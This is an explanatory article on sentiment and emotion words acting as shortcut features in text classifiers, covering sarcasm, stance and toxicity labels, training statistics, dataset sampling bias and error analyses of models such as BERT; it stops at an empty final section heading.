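# Sentiment and emotion words as shortcuts in text classifiers

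## What sentiment, irony and shortcut features are

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use classifiers to count satisfied and dissatisfied customers, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. Classifiers can misclassify sentences like those in this post from a stranded traveller: "Great, another delay. I just love spending Friday night at the airport." The writer is plainly annoyed, but "great" and "love" are strongly positive words, so a classifier that relies on them will label the post as praise.

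Most classifiers are trained on examples. People label thousands of texts with the correct category, software turns each text into a list of numbers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field, describes how these numbers changed over time. Through the 1990s and 2000s, engineers chose them by hand, recording whether a particular word occurred, how many words appeared on a list of positive terms, and whether a negation came before one of them. Since the 2010s, the numbers have mostly come from neural networks trained on raw text. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was trained on all of Wikipedia and some 800 million words of books before anyone adapted it to a labelled task. Developers can now also ask a large language model for the label in plain English. Training a classifier, however,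 only requires its outputs to match the labels, so it need not work out what the writer meant.

### Five labels for one sentence

Polarity is whether a word or text expresses a positive, negative or neutral evaluation. Psychologists call it valence. A sentiment classifier predicts a text's polarity, sometimes as a star rating or a score between 0 and 1. An emotion classifier predicts labels such as joy or anger. These labels don't always indicate polarity, since surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant.

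Stance is whether a writer is for or against a named target, whatever the mood of the text. Mohammad gives the example of a tweet from the 2012 US presidential campaign, "Romney will be a terrible president". The text is negative, but the writer's stance towards Barack Obama is probably favourable. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive or hateful a text is; *Toxicity on Social Media During the 2022 Mpox Public Health Emergency* defines toxicity as "rude, aggressive, and degrading attitudes and behaviors". A sarcasm detector labels whether a text is sarcastic.

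The correct labels for the airport post are negative, annoyed, against the airline (if the airline is the target), not toxic, and sarcastic. A classifier that used only the post's surface affect, meaning the polarity or emotion that the wording suggests without context, would label it positive, joyful, in favour of the airline, not toxic, and sincere. Only the "not toxic" label would be correct, and only by luck.

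Surface affect comes mostly from affect words, such as "love", "awful" or a swear word, which carry polarity or name an emotion by themselves. Mohammad separates words that have valence as part of their core meaning, such as "good" and "terrible", from words that merely have strong associations, such as "party" and "death". Sentiment lexicons, the word lists that many classifiers have drawn on, record both kinds. "Delay" presumably belongs with the second kind, and it is the only word in the airport post that points towards the intended meaning. A text can also convey frustration without any openly negative term, as in "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off".

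The correct label can depend on convention. A newsreader who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis describes something terrible but may express no feeling about it. Developers have to decide beforehand whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral, and some apparent classifier mistakes only reflect disagreement about that decision.

### Irony, sarcasm and friendly insults

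In verbal irony, the literal words express a different evaluation from the one the speaker means. Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, illustrated it with "I really love this year's summer; weeks and weeks of awful weather" for a public competition on irony detection. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target. The linguist Peter Trudgill, in *The New European*, gives the example of someone who confesses to breaking your favourite vase and gets the reply "Oh, thank you very much!" This reply could hurt the person who broke the vase, whereas the remark about the summer is not aimed at anyone. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and datasets often mix them.

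For the competition, Van Hee and colleagues collected 3,000 tweets whose writers had added the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm or #not, and had three linguistics students sort them. The students judged 2,396 to be ironic. In 1,728 of those, or 72%, the literal and intended evaluations had opposite polarity. Another 267 were verbal irony without this reversal, and 401 described ironic situations, such as a session on event technology that was having internet problems. Reversal is therefore the usual form of irony on Twitter, at least among people who flag it with a hashtag, but more than a quarter of the ironic tweets didn't contain it.

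The airport post follows a pattern that Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013) described in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*. Sarcastic tweets often apply a positive word to something most people dislike, as in "Oh how I love being ignored" and "Absolutely adore it when my bus is late". Negative words about a pleasant situation seemed much rarer. The researchers' program started from the single word "love" and a set of sarcastic tweets. It collected the phrases that followed "love", kept those that appeared mainly in sarcastic tweets, used these to find more positive phrases, and repeated the process. It finished with 239 phrases for negative situations, including "being ignored" and "waking up early".

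In their tests on 3,000 hand-labelled tweets, 23% of which were sarcastic, flagging every tweet that contained a word from a standard positive list caught 75–78% of the sarcastic ones. But only 30–34% of the flagged tweets were sarcastic, not far above the 23% that flagging everything would give. Requiring a positive verb phrase shortly before a negative situation raised that figure to 70%, but the share of sarcastic tweets caught fell to 9%. The combination is a stronger sign of sarcasm than a positive word alone, but detecting it requires knowing which situations are unpleasant, and no list is likely to cover them all.

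Mock impoliteness works in the opposite direction from irony, since speakers use insulting or rude wording that both sides understand as friendly. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on politeness formulas, Beeching and Murphy quote the linguist Geoffrey Leech, who in 1983 called irony "an apparently friendly way of being offensive" and banter "an offensive way of being friendly". On their account, being rude to a friend shows that the two of you are close enough to do without the usual courtesies. For example, the Greek address *re malaka* can mean roughly "dude" or "asshole". Vergis and Terkourafi studied it with questionnaires in *The M-word* and found that the friendly sense prevailed throughout. They suggest that between young men who know each other well, the friendly sense has become automatic and requires no inference. A classifier that receives only the two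 words has no information about the speakers or their relationship. Trudgill remarks that people also miss this kind of joke, sometimes even when the speaker is smiling.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when its usual link to the label breaks. The idea owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been using location. The training pictures could not show that shape was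 the intended feature, since location predicted the label just as well.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts shortcuts in text into three classes. Occurrence shortcuts depend on a particular term, a set of synonyms or a category of words such as city names. Style shortcuts depend on how formal the text is or whose writing it imitates. Concept shortcuts depend on another topic the text discusses, or on the opinion it expresses about that topic.

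Affect words appear in all three classes of shortcut. A classifier that relies on "love", or on any word from a list of positive terms, uses an occurrence shortcut. One that treats casual phrasing with swearing as hostile and formal phrasing as harmless uses a style shortcut. The most instructive case is a concept shortcut, in which the affect words are sincere but describe the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues paired each review of a beer's mouthfeel with a review of a beer's smell that had the same rating, then trained BERT to predict the mouthfeel rating from the combined text. It was right on 91.2% of test texts built the same way, but on only 69.5% when the smell reviews had mismatched ratings. Both tests included the remarks about mouthfeel, so the model had been relying partly on praise or complaints about the smell.

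They also inserted a neutral word, "honestly", into restaurant reviews, with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 36.4% when they reversed the pattern. Both experiments used artificially strong correlations, so they show what a classifier can learn but give little evidence of how often this happens with naturally occurring data.

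### Defeasible evidence and mere correlates

A definition of shortcuts that treats "love" and "honestly" alike is misleading, because "love" usually has something to do with how good a restaurant is and "honestly" does not.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", taken from a collection of reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive labels because the reviewers like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips it. In his toy model, every review is about pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the data, and the other two combinations each make up (1 − α)/4. The chance that a pizza review is positive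 is therefore (1 + α)/2. When α is 0.6, that chance is 80%, so "pizza" looks like a useful sign of a positive review. Among sushi lovers with α at −0.6, it is 20%, and a classifier that treats "pizza" as positive would be wrong about 80% of pizza reviews, even though no word has changed its meaning. Eisenstein argues more broadly that such frequencies shift easily from one setting to another, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. He also shows that almost every word correlates with the label to some extent, so identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

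Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put the same difference into two probabilities, each computed with the rest of the text held fixed:

- The probability of necessity: given a text that has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if something else replaces the feature?
- The probability of sufficiency: given a text with neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

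A film director's name in a review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and is irrelevant. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge "not good" but can't determine the sentiment from it alone. Even an ideal reader must rely on such a word. For Joshi and colleagues, the mistake is relying on it while ignoring everything it combines with.

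When the task is sentiment, an affect word is evidence of this second sort. It is real evidence, but context can override it. "Love" means approval unless the reader has some reason to set that meaning aside, such as the mention of a Friday night spent at the airport. A counterfactual edit, which changes one property of a text and leaves the others as they were, shows how much the word matters in a particular sentence. If the post is changed to "Ugh, another delay. I just hate spending Friday night at the airport," its polarity is still negative and its stance towards the airline is the same. Only the sarcasm label flips. The same swap in "I love strawberry ice cream" flips the polarity.

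In stance, truth and toxicity tasks, a word's polarity may correlate with the label, but it doesn't point to one label by default. "Terrible" counts in Obama's favour when it describes Romney and against him when it describes Obama. An accurate report of an earthquake is full of negative words, and an advertisement for a fake cure can be cheerful throughout. If negative wording and the label "against" go together in a dataset, the correlation comes from how people gathered the texts.

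This distinction is not always clear. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in the Romney tweet changes the stance, so the word matters even though its polarity alone doesn't determine the stance. Toxicity is the hardest case. Removing the insult from a real attack often leaves no attack, so the insult has a high probability of necessity. It is still a correlate, because the label concerns hostility towards a person, and friends can swear at each other without hostility.

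### Where reliance becomes visible

Texts fall into four cells, depending on whether their surface affect is positive or negative and whether the correct label agrees with it. The correct polarity is in brackets. The ice-cream sentence comes from *Geometry of Compositionality* (Gong, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016), which pairs it with a sarcastic "I love going to the dentist".

| Surface affect | Correct label agrees | Correct label disagrees |
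|---|---|---|
| Positive | "I love strawberry ice cream." (positive) | "Great, another delay. I just love spending Friday night at the airport." (negative) |
| Negative | "Another delay. I hate this airport." (negative) | "You lucky bastard, you got the upgrade! So pleased for you." (positive) |

Imagine a crude program that outputs the polarity of the strongest affect word in a text. It gets both sentences in the "agrees" column right and both in the "disagrees" column wrong, while a careful human reader gets all four right. A tester can't tell the two apart using only texts whose label agrees with their surface affect, no matter how many they collect. If such texts make up 95% of a test set, the program scores 95%. Geirhos and colleagues recommend pictures in which two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Sarcasm and friendly insults create the same kind of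 conflict in text.

The table also applies to other tasks once each label is paired with a polarity. If Obama is the target and "in favour" is paired with positive wording, the Romney tweet has negative wording that disagrees with its label. For toxicity, if "toxic" is paired with negative wording, a polite threat has positive wording that disagrees with its label.

A tester needs examples of both kinds of disagreement. A program that had only learned that people who mention airports and delays are usually complaining would label the airport post correctly. So would a program that labels every text negative, but it would get the friendly insult wrong.

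Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because a text whose label disagrees with its surface may be hard for an unrelated reason. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with a different shortcut, in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words. On pairs that shared their words but where the correct answer was no, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on one specially written test set and 93.6% of the time on pairs from the ordinary data. The specially written pairs also contained grammar that was rare in the training texts, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a classifier could get a sarcastic post wrong because the post is full of slang, so it is fairer to compare that post with a sincere one in the same slang.

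## Training-data statistics: why a classifier learns to rely on emotion words

Ordinary training can make a classifier behave much like a crude program that outputs the polarity of the strongest affect word, if affect words and labels usually go together in the training data. This is easiest to see in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and assigns each word a number called a weight. To label a text, the model adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a probability.

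### From association to weight

With invented weights of +1.5 for "great", +1.2 for "love", −0.8 for "delay" and 0 for every other word, the airport post has a sum of 1.9. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) converts a sum of 0 into a probability of 50% and a sum of 1.9 into about 87%, so the model labels the complaint positive.

Training sets the weights by correcting the model's errors. All weights start at zero, so the model gives the first training text a 50% probability of being positive. For each text, the training procedure subtracts the predicted probability from the correct label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and adds a small fraction of the difference to the weight of every word in the text. Each positive review containing "great" raises the word's weight, and each negative one lowers it. Reviewers mostly use "great" in praise, so its weight climbs, while the weight of "at" stays near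 zero because the word appears about equally in praise and complaints.

Sarcastic texts also affect the weights. If the airport post is in the training data with the label "negative", the difference is 0 − 0.87. Changing each weight by one tenth of this difference lowers the three weights to about 1.41, 1.11 and −0.89, and the probability drops from 87% to 84%. But the next few sincere uses of "great" and "love" raise their weights again.

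If a model's only feature is whether a text contains a positive word, and 97 of 100 texts with such a word are sincere and 3 are ironic, the feature's weight stops changing once the model gives each text a 97% probability of being positive. At that point, each sincere text raises the weight by 0.03 units and each ironic text lowers it by 0.97, so the two totals of 2.91 cancel out. The ironic texts have made the model slightly less confident, but it still misclassifies all three.

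The model would classify the airport post correctly if the weight for "delay" were much more negative, below −2.7. But it would then also classify "Great crew, love this airline, never a delay" as negative, unless another word's weight offset that of "delay". A model that only adds up word weights can't represent how a particular situation changes what "love" means.

Neural networks such as BERT can represent combinations of words, but they also learn by correcting errors, so a frequent association between a word and a label can dominate their training.

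*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. Before training, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted", so a neutral word had taken on the role of an affect word. The model was right on 95.7% of test reviews that followed the same pattern, but on only 53.3% of reviews that contained these words but did not follow the pattern, which is close to chance.

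The researchers had made that link artificially strong, although "Spielberg" also drifted towards "exquisite" and "remarkable" in ordinary film reviews. Real affect words don't depend on such drift. Yin and Zubiaga (2022) point out in *Hidden behind the obvious* that a pre-trained model encodes the offensive meaning of slurs before it receives any labels.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 3% of texts with positive words are ironic and the rest are sincere praise. The rule "positive word means positive" is then right on 97% of these texts and wrong on every ironic one. The 3% is invented but plausible. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, examined the tweets that Riloff and colleagues had collected and found that annotators had judged 26 of the 1,001 without a sarcasm hashtag, or 2.6%, to be sarcastic.

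A classifier that catches half of the irony but mislabels 2% of the sincere praise has an accuracy of 0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 96.6%. The rule never detects irony but has an accuracy of 97%, so a developer who chooses by average accuracy will keep it. Averaging the accuracy on sincere texts and the accuracy on ironic texts reverses the ranking, with 50% for the rule and 74% for the other classifier, but someone must first mark which texts are ironic.

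### Statistics for finding suspicious words

Researchers can count how often each word appears with each label to look for words that may lead a classifier to learn this kind of rule. The conditional label probability is the share of texts with a given label among those that contain the word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the label's share of the whole dataset. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 0 means no association, and a PMI of 1 means the label is twice as common among texts with the word as it is overall.

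A word's odds ratio is the number of positive texts per negative text among texts that contain it, divided by the same figure among texts that don't. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) calculated odds ratios for groups of words in film reviews. In SST-2, a collection of short passages, 83% of those containing "love", "enjoy" or "liked" were positive (odds ratio 3.87). In longer reviews from IMDB, 84% of those containing "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible" were negative (odds ratio 6.67). The exceptions, around one in six, presumably include texts with negation, irony or remarks about other films.

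These measures can mislead when a word is rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore used a z-statistic, which also takes into account how often the word occurs:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p is the observed share of the label, p₀ the share expected if the word were uninformative, and n the number of occurrences. For a word that occurs 400 times, 60% of them in positive texts, against an expected 50%, the top of the fraction is 0.10 and the bottom is √(0.25/400), or 0.025. So z is 4. Some invented cases show how it differs from PMI:

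| Occurrences | Share positive | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.26 | 1 |
| 400 | 60% | 0.26 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 0.06 | 4 |

PMI ranks the word that occurs once above all the others, while its z-score is low because one occurrence is weak evidence. But a word with a 52% association can have the same z-score as one with a 60% association if the weaker word is common enough. The z-score therefore measures how sure an analyst can be that a link exists, and is a poor measure of the link's strength.

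Testing many words also produces false positives. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they set a stricter threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. Very many words in SNLI passed it, though the word in the worked example would not have.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as a defect. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word gives any information about the label. If two labels are equally common, each has a probability of 50% whichever word is present. They argue that language understanding should be such a task. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated, metaphorical or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation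 between "amazing" and praise reflects how often film reviewers use the word in certain ways, and a model that relies on it has learned those frequencies instead of how words combine.

They also model how such correlations arise. If half the texts containing "amazing" are positive, and a person discards each negative one with probability r, the positive share of those that remain is 1/(2 − r). When r is one third, the share is 60%. Collecting more texts in the same way keeps the share at about 60% and makes the skew more certain, with z rising from 4 at 400 occurrences to 20 at 10,000.

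Affect words ought to correlate with sentiment, and Eisenstein shows how strange a dataset would have to be for them not to. Suppose reviewers word 90% of their positive reviews as "the pizza was delicious" and 10% as "the pizza wasn't disappointing". For "delicious" to give no information about sentiment, 90% of negative reviews would have to read "the pizza wasn't delicious" and 10% "the pizza was disappointing". Joshi and colleagues likewise reject the requirement that a word appear equally often with each label when the label really depends on that word.

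Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that splitting each word evenly between the labels wouldn't solve the problem. In their example of four training texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too just moves the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn.

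They also think that a model, like a person, needs to fall back on a word's usual meaning when context is missing. They acknowledge that this can go wrong. A version of RoBERTa trained on SST-2 classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, even though the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. They object to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding. For sentiment, the objection seems right, because a classifier that gave "love" no weight would do worse on sentences about ice cream and no better on sentences about airports.

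An even split is a more reasonable requirement for sarcasm, stance and toxicity datasets, where polarity only correlates with the label.

### How data collection strengthens the link

Abusive tweets are rare, so people who build abuse datasets have trouble finding enough examples. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the type of abuse. They drew 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random. The other 12.5% had to have a strongly negative polarity score and at least one word from two lists of slurs and swear words, so politely worded abuse could get into the dataset only through the random part.

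Yin and Zubiaga later searched a larger version of the dataset, with almost 100,000 tweets, for words from the same two lists. Annotators had labelled 26,428 of the 31,945 tweets with a listed word as offensive or abusive (83%), compared with 5,687 of the 68,051 without one (8%). The odds ratio is (26,428/5,517) / (5,687/62,364), or about 52.5, many times higher than the odds ratios for affect words in film reviews.

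Besides selection, annotation was also a cause. The annotators had received only brief definitions, and Yin and Zubiaga found that they often judged by the words themselves. For instance, they might label a tweet hateful because it contained a slur, even though the writer was using it in a reclaimed, friendly sense.

Davidson and colleagues collected a second abuse dataset by searching for slurs, and all but 220 of its 24,783 posts contain a listed word. Of the posts that contain one, 84% are offensive or abusive, almost the same share as in the Founta data. Yet when Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each dataset, the version trained on the Davidson data was much less likely to flag harmless posts that contained listed words. This is probably because the presence of a listed word can't separate the labels when nearly every post has one, so the model has to learn other features. In the Founta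 data, tens of thousands of harmless tweets contain no swearing, so the listed words separate the labels very well. Davidson's annotators were also explicitly told not to judge by words alone, which may explain part of the difference.

Such sampling can inflate benchmark scores. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that classifiers scored much lower than published results suggested when tested in more realistic settings with less of this bias.

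To build sarcasm datasets, researchers usually collect tweets tagged #sarcasm, remove the tag, and treat untagged tweets as sincere. Oprea and Magdy list several faults in this method. Some people use the tag to discuss sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and many sarcastic writers never use it. Those who do may be marking sarcasm that readers would otherwise miss. In Riloff and colleagues' dataset, annotators judged 58% of the tagged tweets not to be sarcastic. A detector can also learn to rely on other hashtags that appear alongside #sarcasm.

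Because of this sampling, the same affect word can predict different labels in different datasets. In sentiment data, "love" predicts praise, but in Riloff and colleagues' data, tweets containing a positive word were somewhat more likely to be sarcastic.

Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users to submit their own sarcastic and sincere tweets and explain the sarcastic ones. They collected 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones. Existing detectors had reached F-scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets, but none exceeded 0.364 on the new tweets. The F-score combines the share of flagged texts that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic texts that are flagged. Part of the drop occurred because the new tweets were hard to classify, since even human annotators reached only 0.616.

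The shortage of ironic examples is also hard to fix afterwards. In *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), an entry in a sarcasm-detection competition, researchers added sarcastic headlines and a general sentiment dataset to these tweets. Every addition made their detector worse, which they attributed to differences in how people had collected and labelled the texts.

### Correlation in the data and use by the model

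These statistics describe datasets, so they do not show that a trained model uses the correlations. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models do this by giving them single words as input. When trained on SNLI, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the highest z-statistics than for words with the lowest. For a RoBERTa model trained on a far smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. However, a model may treat a word differently in a sentence than on its own. Ravuru and Srivastava detected no reliance on any of the 13 groups of affect words that they edited out of film reviews.

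Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, found a similar gap with words that carry no sentiment. They reduced reviews to shuffled stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", and trained BERT on them. It correctly predicted the sentiment of 77% of Yelp reviews and 69% of IMDB reviews, where guessing would give 50%. But when they trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words, its accuracy was only 58%. They also trained a network of the same design without BERT's earlier training on general text. After both had learned sentiment from the same film reviews, this network's predictions on tweets clearly followed the reviews' stop-word pattern, while BERT's followed it only mildly.

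## Error analyses: how sentiment classifiers misread ironic text

A model may handle ordinary sentences differently from unusual inputs such as single words and shuffled stop words. In an error analysis, researchers run a trained classifier on ordinary test sentences, collect those it mislabels, and sort them by apparent cause. If affect words often mislead sentiment classifiers, ironic sentences should be among the mistakes.

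*You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves* (2024) describes an early comparison in which Abbasi and colleagues ran 20 sentiment tools on tweets about five industries. The tools' main error was failing to recognise what users intended. That category could include misread irony, but it is too broad to show how many of the errors irony caused.

### Sentences that four classifiers all missed

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, looked for sentences that were hard for every type of classifier then in common use. They trained four models on each of six collections of English sentences, including news, hotel reviews, film reviews and tweets. The models were a bag-of-words model; a BiLSTM, which is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions; and the pre-trained language models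 ELMo and BERT. BERT did best on all six collections, with accuracies from 53.0% on film reviews, which had five grades of sentiment, to 84.2% on hotel reviews.

All four models misclassified the same 1,113 test sentences. The researchers judged that 277 of these, about a quarter, had the wrong label in the original dataset, so the models' answers may have been right. They removed these, which left 836 sentences, or 11.7% of the test set. They tagged each sentence with every linguistic feature that applied. Some of the counts are below, with examples the researchers made up to explain the tags.

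| Tag | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No sentiment | 214 | "The president will hold a talk tomorrow." |
| Mixed polarity | 185 | "The plot was nice, but a little slow." |
| Non-standard spelling | 180 | "It was awesoooome." |
| Desirable element | 144 | "It had a pool." |
| Idiom | 132 | "It's not my cup of tea." |
| Strong label | 122 | "It was incredible." |
| Negation | 97 | "It was not good." |
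| World knowledge | 81 | "It was 2 minutes from the beach." |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | "I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning." |
| Polarity shifter | 50 | "They denied him the scholarship" |
| Emoji | 46 | ":)" |

The 58 sarcastic or ironic sentences make up at most 7% of the set, but this figure may understate the problem because the tags overlap. Barnes and colleagues note that strongly negative sentences were often understated or ironic, as in "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine", and that many of the sentences requiring world knowledge were also ironic.

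An ironic sentence can also lack any misleading affect word. One reviewer wrote, "All prints of this film should be sent to and buried on Pluto." No word in it is openly positive, so a classifier that gets it wrong probably missed what burial on Pluto implies about a film. The emoji errors are more direct evidence of reliance on surface affect. More than half combined a positive emoji with a negative label. In one example, a Twitter user predicted that Princess Leia would be "gutted" and ended the tweet with a smiley.

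The count of 58 also can't be converted to a failure rate, because the total number of ironic sentences in the test sets is unknown. If there were 80, all four models failed on nearly three quarters of them. If there were 800, they failed on 7%, which is lower than their failure rate on test sentences in general. Finding the total would require tagging the correctly classified sentences as well.

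Barnes and colleagues compared correctly classified and misclassified sentences that contained a negation. In 80% of the correctly classified sentences, the negation did not apply to the sentiment words, as in "We didn't take the bus, and the hotel was lovely." This was true of only 25% of the misclassified ones. They concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which leads to errors when a negation does affect the sentiment. They also checked whether the models had trouble when the negation was far from the sentiment word, but the average distance was almost the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.7 words.

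The selection rule also limits the results. The set excludes ironic sentences in which "great" misled the bag-of-words model but BERT used the context correctly. It also excludes sentences that BERT misread if a weaker model happened to guess right. The set therefore can't show how much better BERT was at irony than a model that only adds up word weights.

Barnes and colleagues then used the set to test a different way of training BERT. The film reviews came with labels for 155,019 phrases as well as 8,544 whole sentences, so a model could learn directly that "good" and "not good" have opposite polarity. Training on phrases raised BERT's accuracy from 23.0% to 31.1% on the hard sentences and from 23.9% to 38.6% on those with negation. On the ironic ones, accuracy went from 20.8% to 18.8%, a difference of about one sentence. The comparison favoured the new model, because the old model had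 got all of the set's film sentences wrong. Accuracy on irony still didn't improve, possibly because the phrase "I love it" is positive by itself and only the rest of the sentence makes it ironic.

### Customer service messages

Sentiment classifiers are useful in customer service, where complaints are common and people on both sides often write politely. For *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), Misra, Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 89,552 tweets from companies' customer service pages. About 26% contained a negation word, roughly twice the rate in an earlier Twitter collection. In a sample of 2,000 tweets, annotators found that 247 of the 2,921 negation words, or 8%, did not negate anything. For example, the "not" in "He could not help me more" is part of a compliment. Another tweet, in which a company says "Sorry to hear this" and offers help, is labeled positive, although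 "sorry" suggests the opposite.

Many unhappy customers use no emotional words. *From TextBlob to LLM Agents* (2026) tested 17 approaches, including 12 language models from six vendors, on messages to a technical support service for businesses. The researchers used the customers' own satisfaction scores as the correct answers instead of labels from outside readers. All 12 language models missed the same 38% of dissatisfied customers, which the researchers attributed to administrative requests that lacked emotional language. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.347, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 41% of messages neutral.

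These results fit the idea that language models rely on emotional wording and answer "neutral" when there is none. However, a customer who politely asks for an invoice may be unhappy about something the message never mentions, and a human reader would miss that too. The 38% probably includes both messages the models misread and messages that didn't show how the customer felt.

### Recognising sarcasm and assigning polarity

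A sentiment classifier can label the airport post correctly without detecting the sarcasm, for example by associating airports and delays with complaints. Conversely, a language model might correctly label the post as sarcastic but still classify its sentiment as positive.

Running a sarcasm detector first and reversing the polarity of every text it flags would introduce new errors even if the detector were perfect, because more than a quarter of Van Hee and colleagues' ironic tweets involved no such reversal.

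*Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from emojis. The researchers scored the words of 15,398 tweets with VADER, a program that uses a list of affect words, and compared the result with the usual polarity of each tweet's main emoji. The two matched in 60.8% of the non-sarcastic tweets and 55.3% of the sarcastic ones. If sarcastic writers regularly put an angry face after cheerful words, the gap would be much larger than 5.5 percentage points. Emojis can be sarcastic too, though, so a match doesn't prove the writer was sincere.

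### The same meaning in two wordings

A better test would compare a sarcastic text with a literal one that means the same thing. The dataset iSarcasmEval, which Ibrahim Abu Farha, Silviu Oprea and colleagues built for a 2022 competition, allows this comparison. As in Oprea and Magdy's earlier dataset, people supplied their own sarcastic texts, but they also rephrased each one to give the same message without sarcasm. The writer of the airport post might have rephrased it as "My flight is late again and I hate being stuck here on a Friday night."

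Both versions have the same intended polarity, so a sentiment classifier should give them the same label. If it labels the literal version negative and the sarcastic version positive, the topic can't be the reason, because both versions are about a late flight. If it labels both positive, it has a more general problem with complaints about travel. A researcher could therefore count how often the classifier gets the sarcastic version wrong among all the pairs whose literal version it gets right. This would largely solve the problem of the missing denominator in Barnes and colleagues' count.

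The pairs are not perfectly matched. A writer who rephrases a sarcastic remark may also make it longer, drop the slang, or name a problem that the original only hinted at. Any of these changes could help the classifier. The competition asked systems to pick the sarcastic version from each pair, which tests sarcasm recognition rather than polarity classification.

Asking writers what they meant has a further advantage, because outside readers may not know. In *SEnti-Analyzer* (2022), a study of communication in software projects, writers and outside readers gave the same sentiment label to only 60 of 96 statements. The study's classifier agreed with the writers on 62 and with the readers on 61, so it matched the writers about as well as the readers did. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside labels with the emotions that writers reported. Annotators from the writer's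 own demographic group matched those reports better than other annotators did, and language models matched them better than either group.

iSarcasmEval does not include polarity labels, which restricts what researchers can do with the sarcastic tweets alone. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, ran a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets over 867 sarcastic and 2,601 non-sarcastic texts from the dataset. Without correct answers, Shroff could only measure the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen label. This averaged 0.741 on sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the others.

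Shroff interprets the gap in confidence as a sign that the classifier's scores reflect uncertainty about irony. The gap is statistically reliable but very small. Shroff's test statistic implies that a random sarcastic tweet gets a lower confidence score than a random non-sarcastic one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company that sent low-confidence tweets to a human reviewer would miss most of the sarcastic ones.

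### Language models in 2025 and 2026

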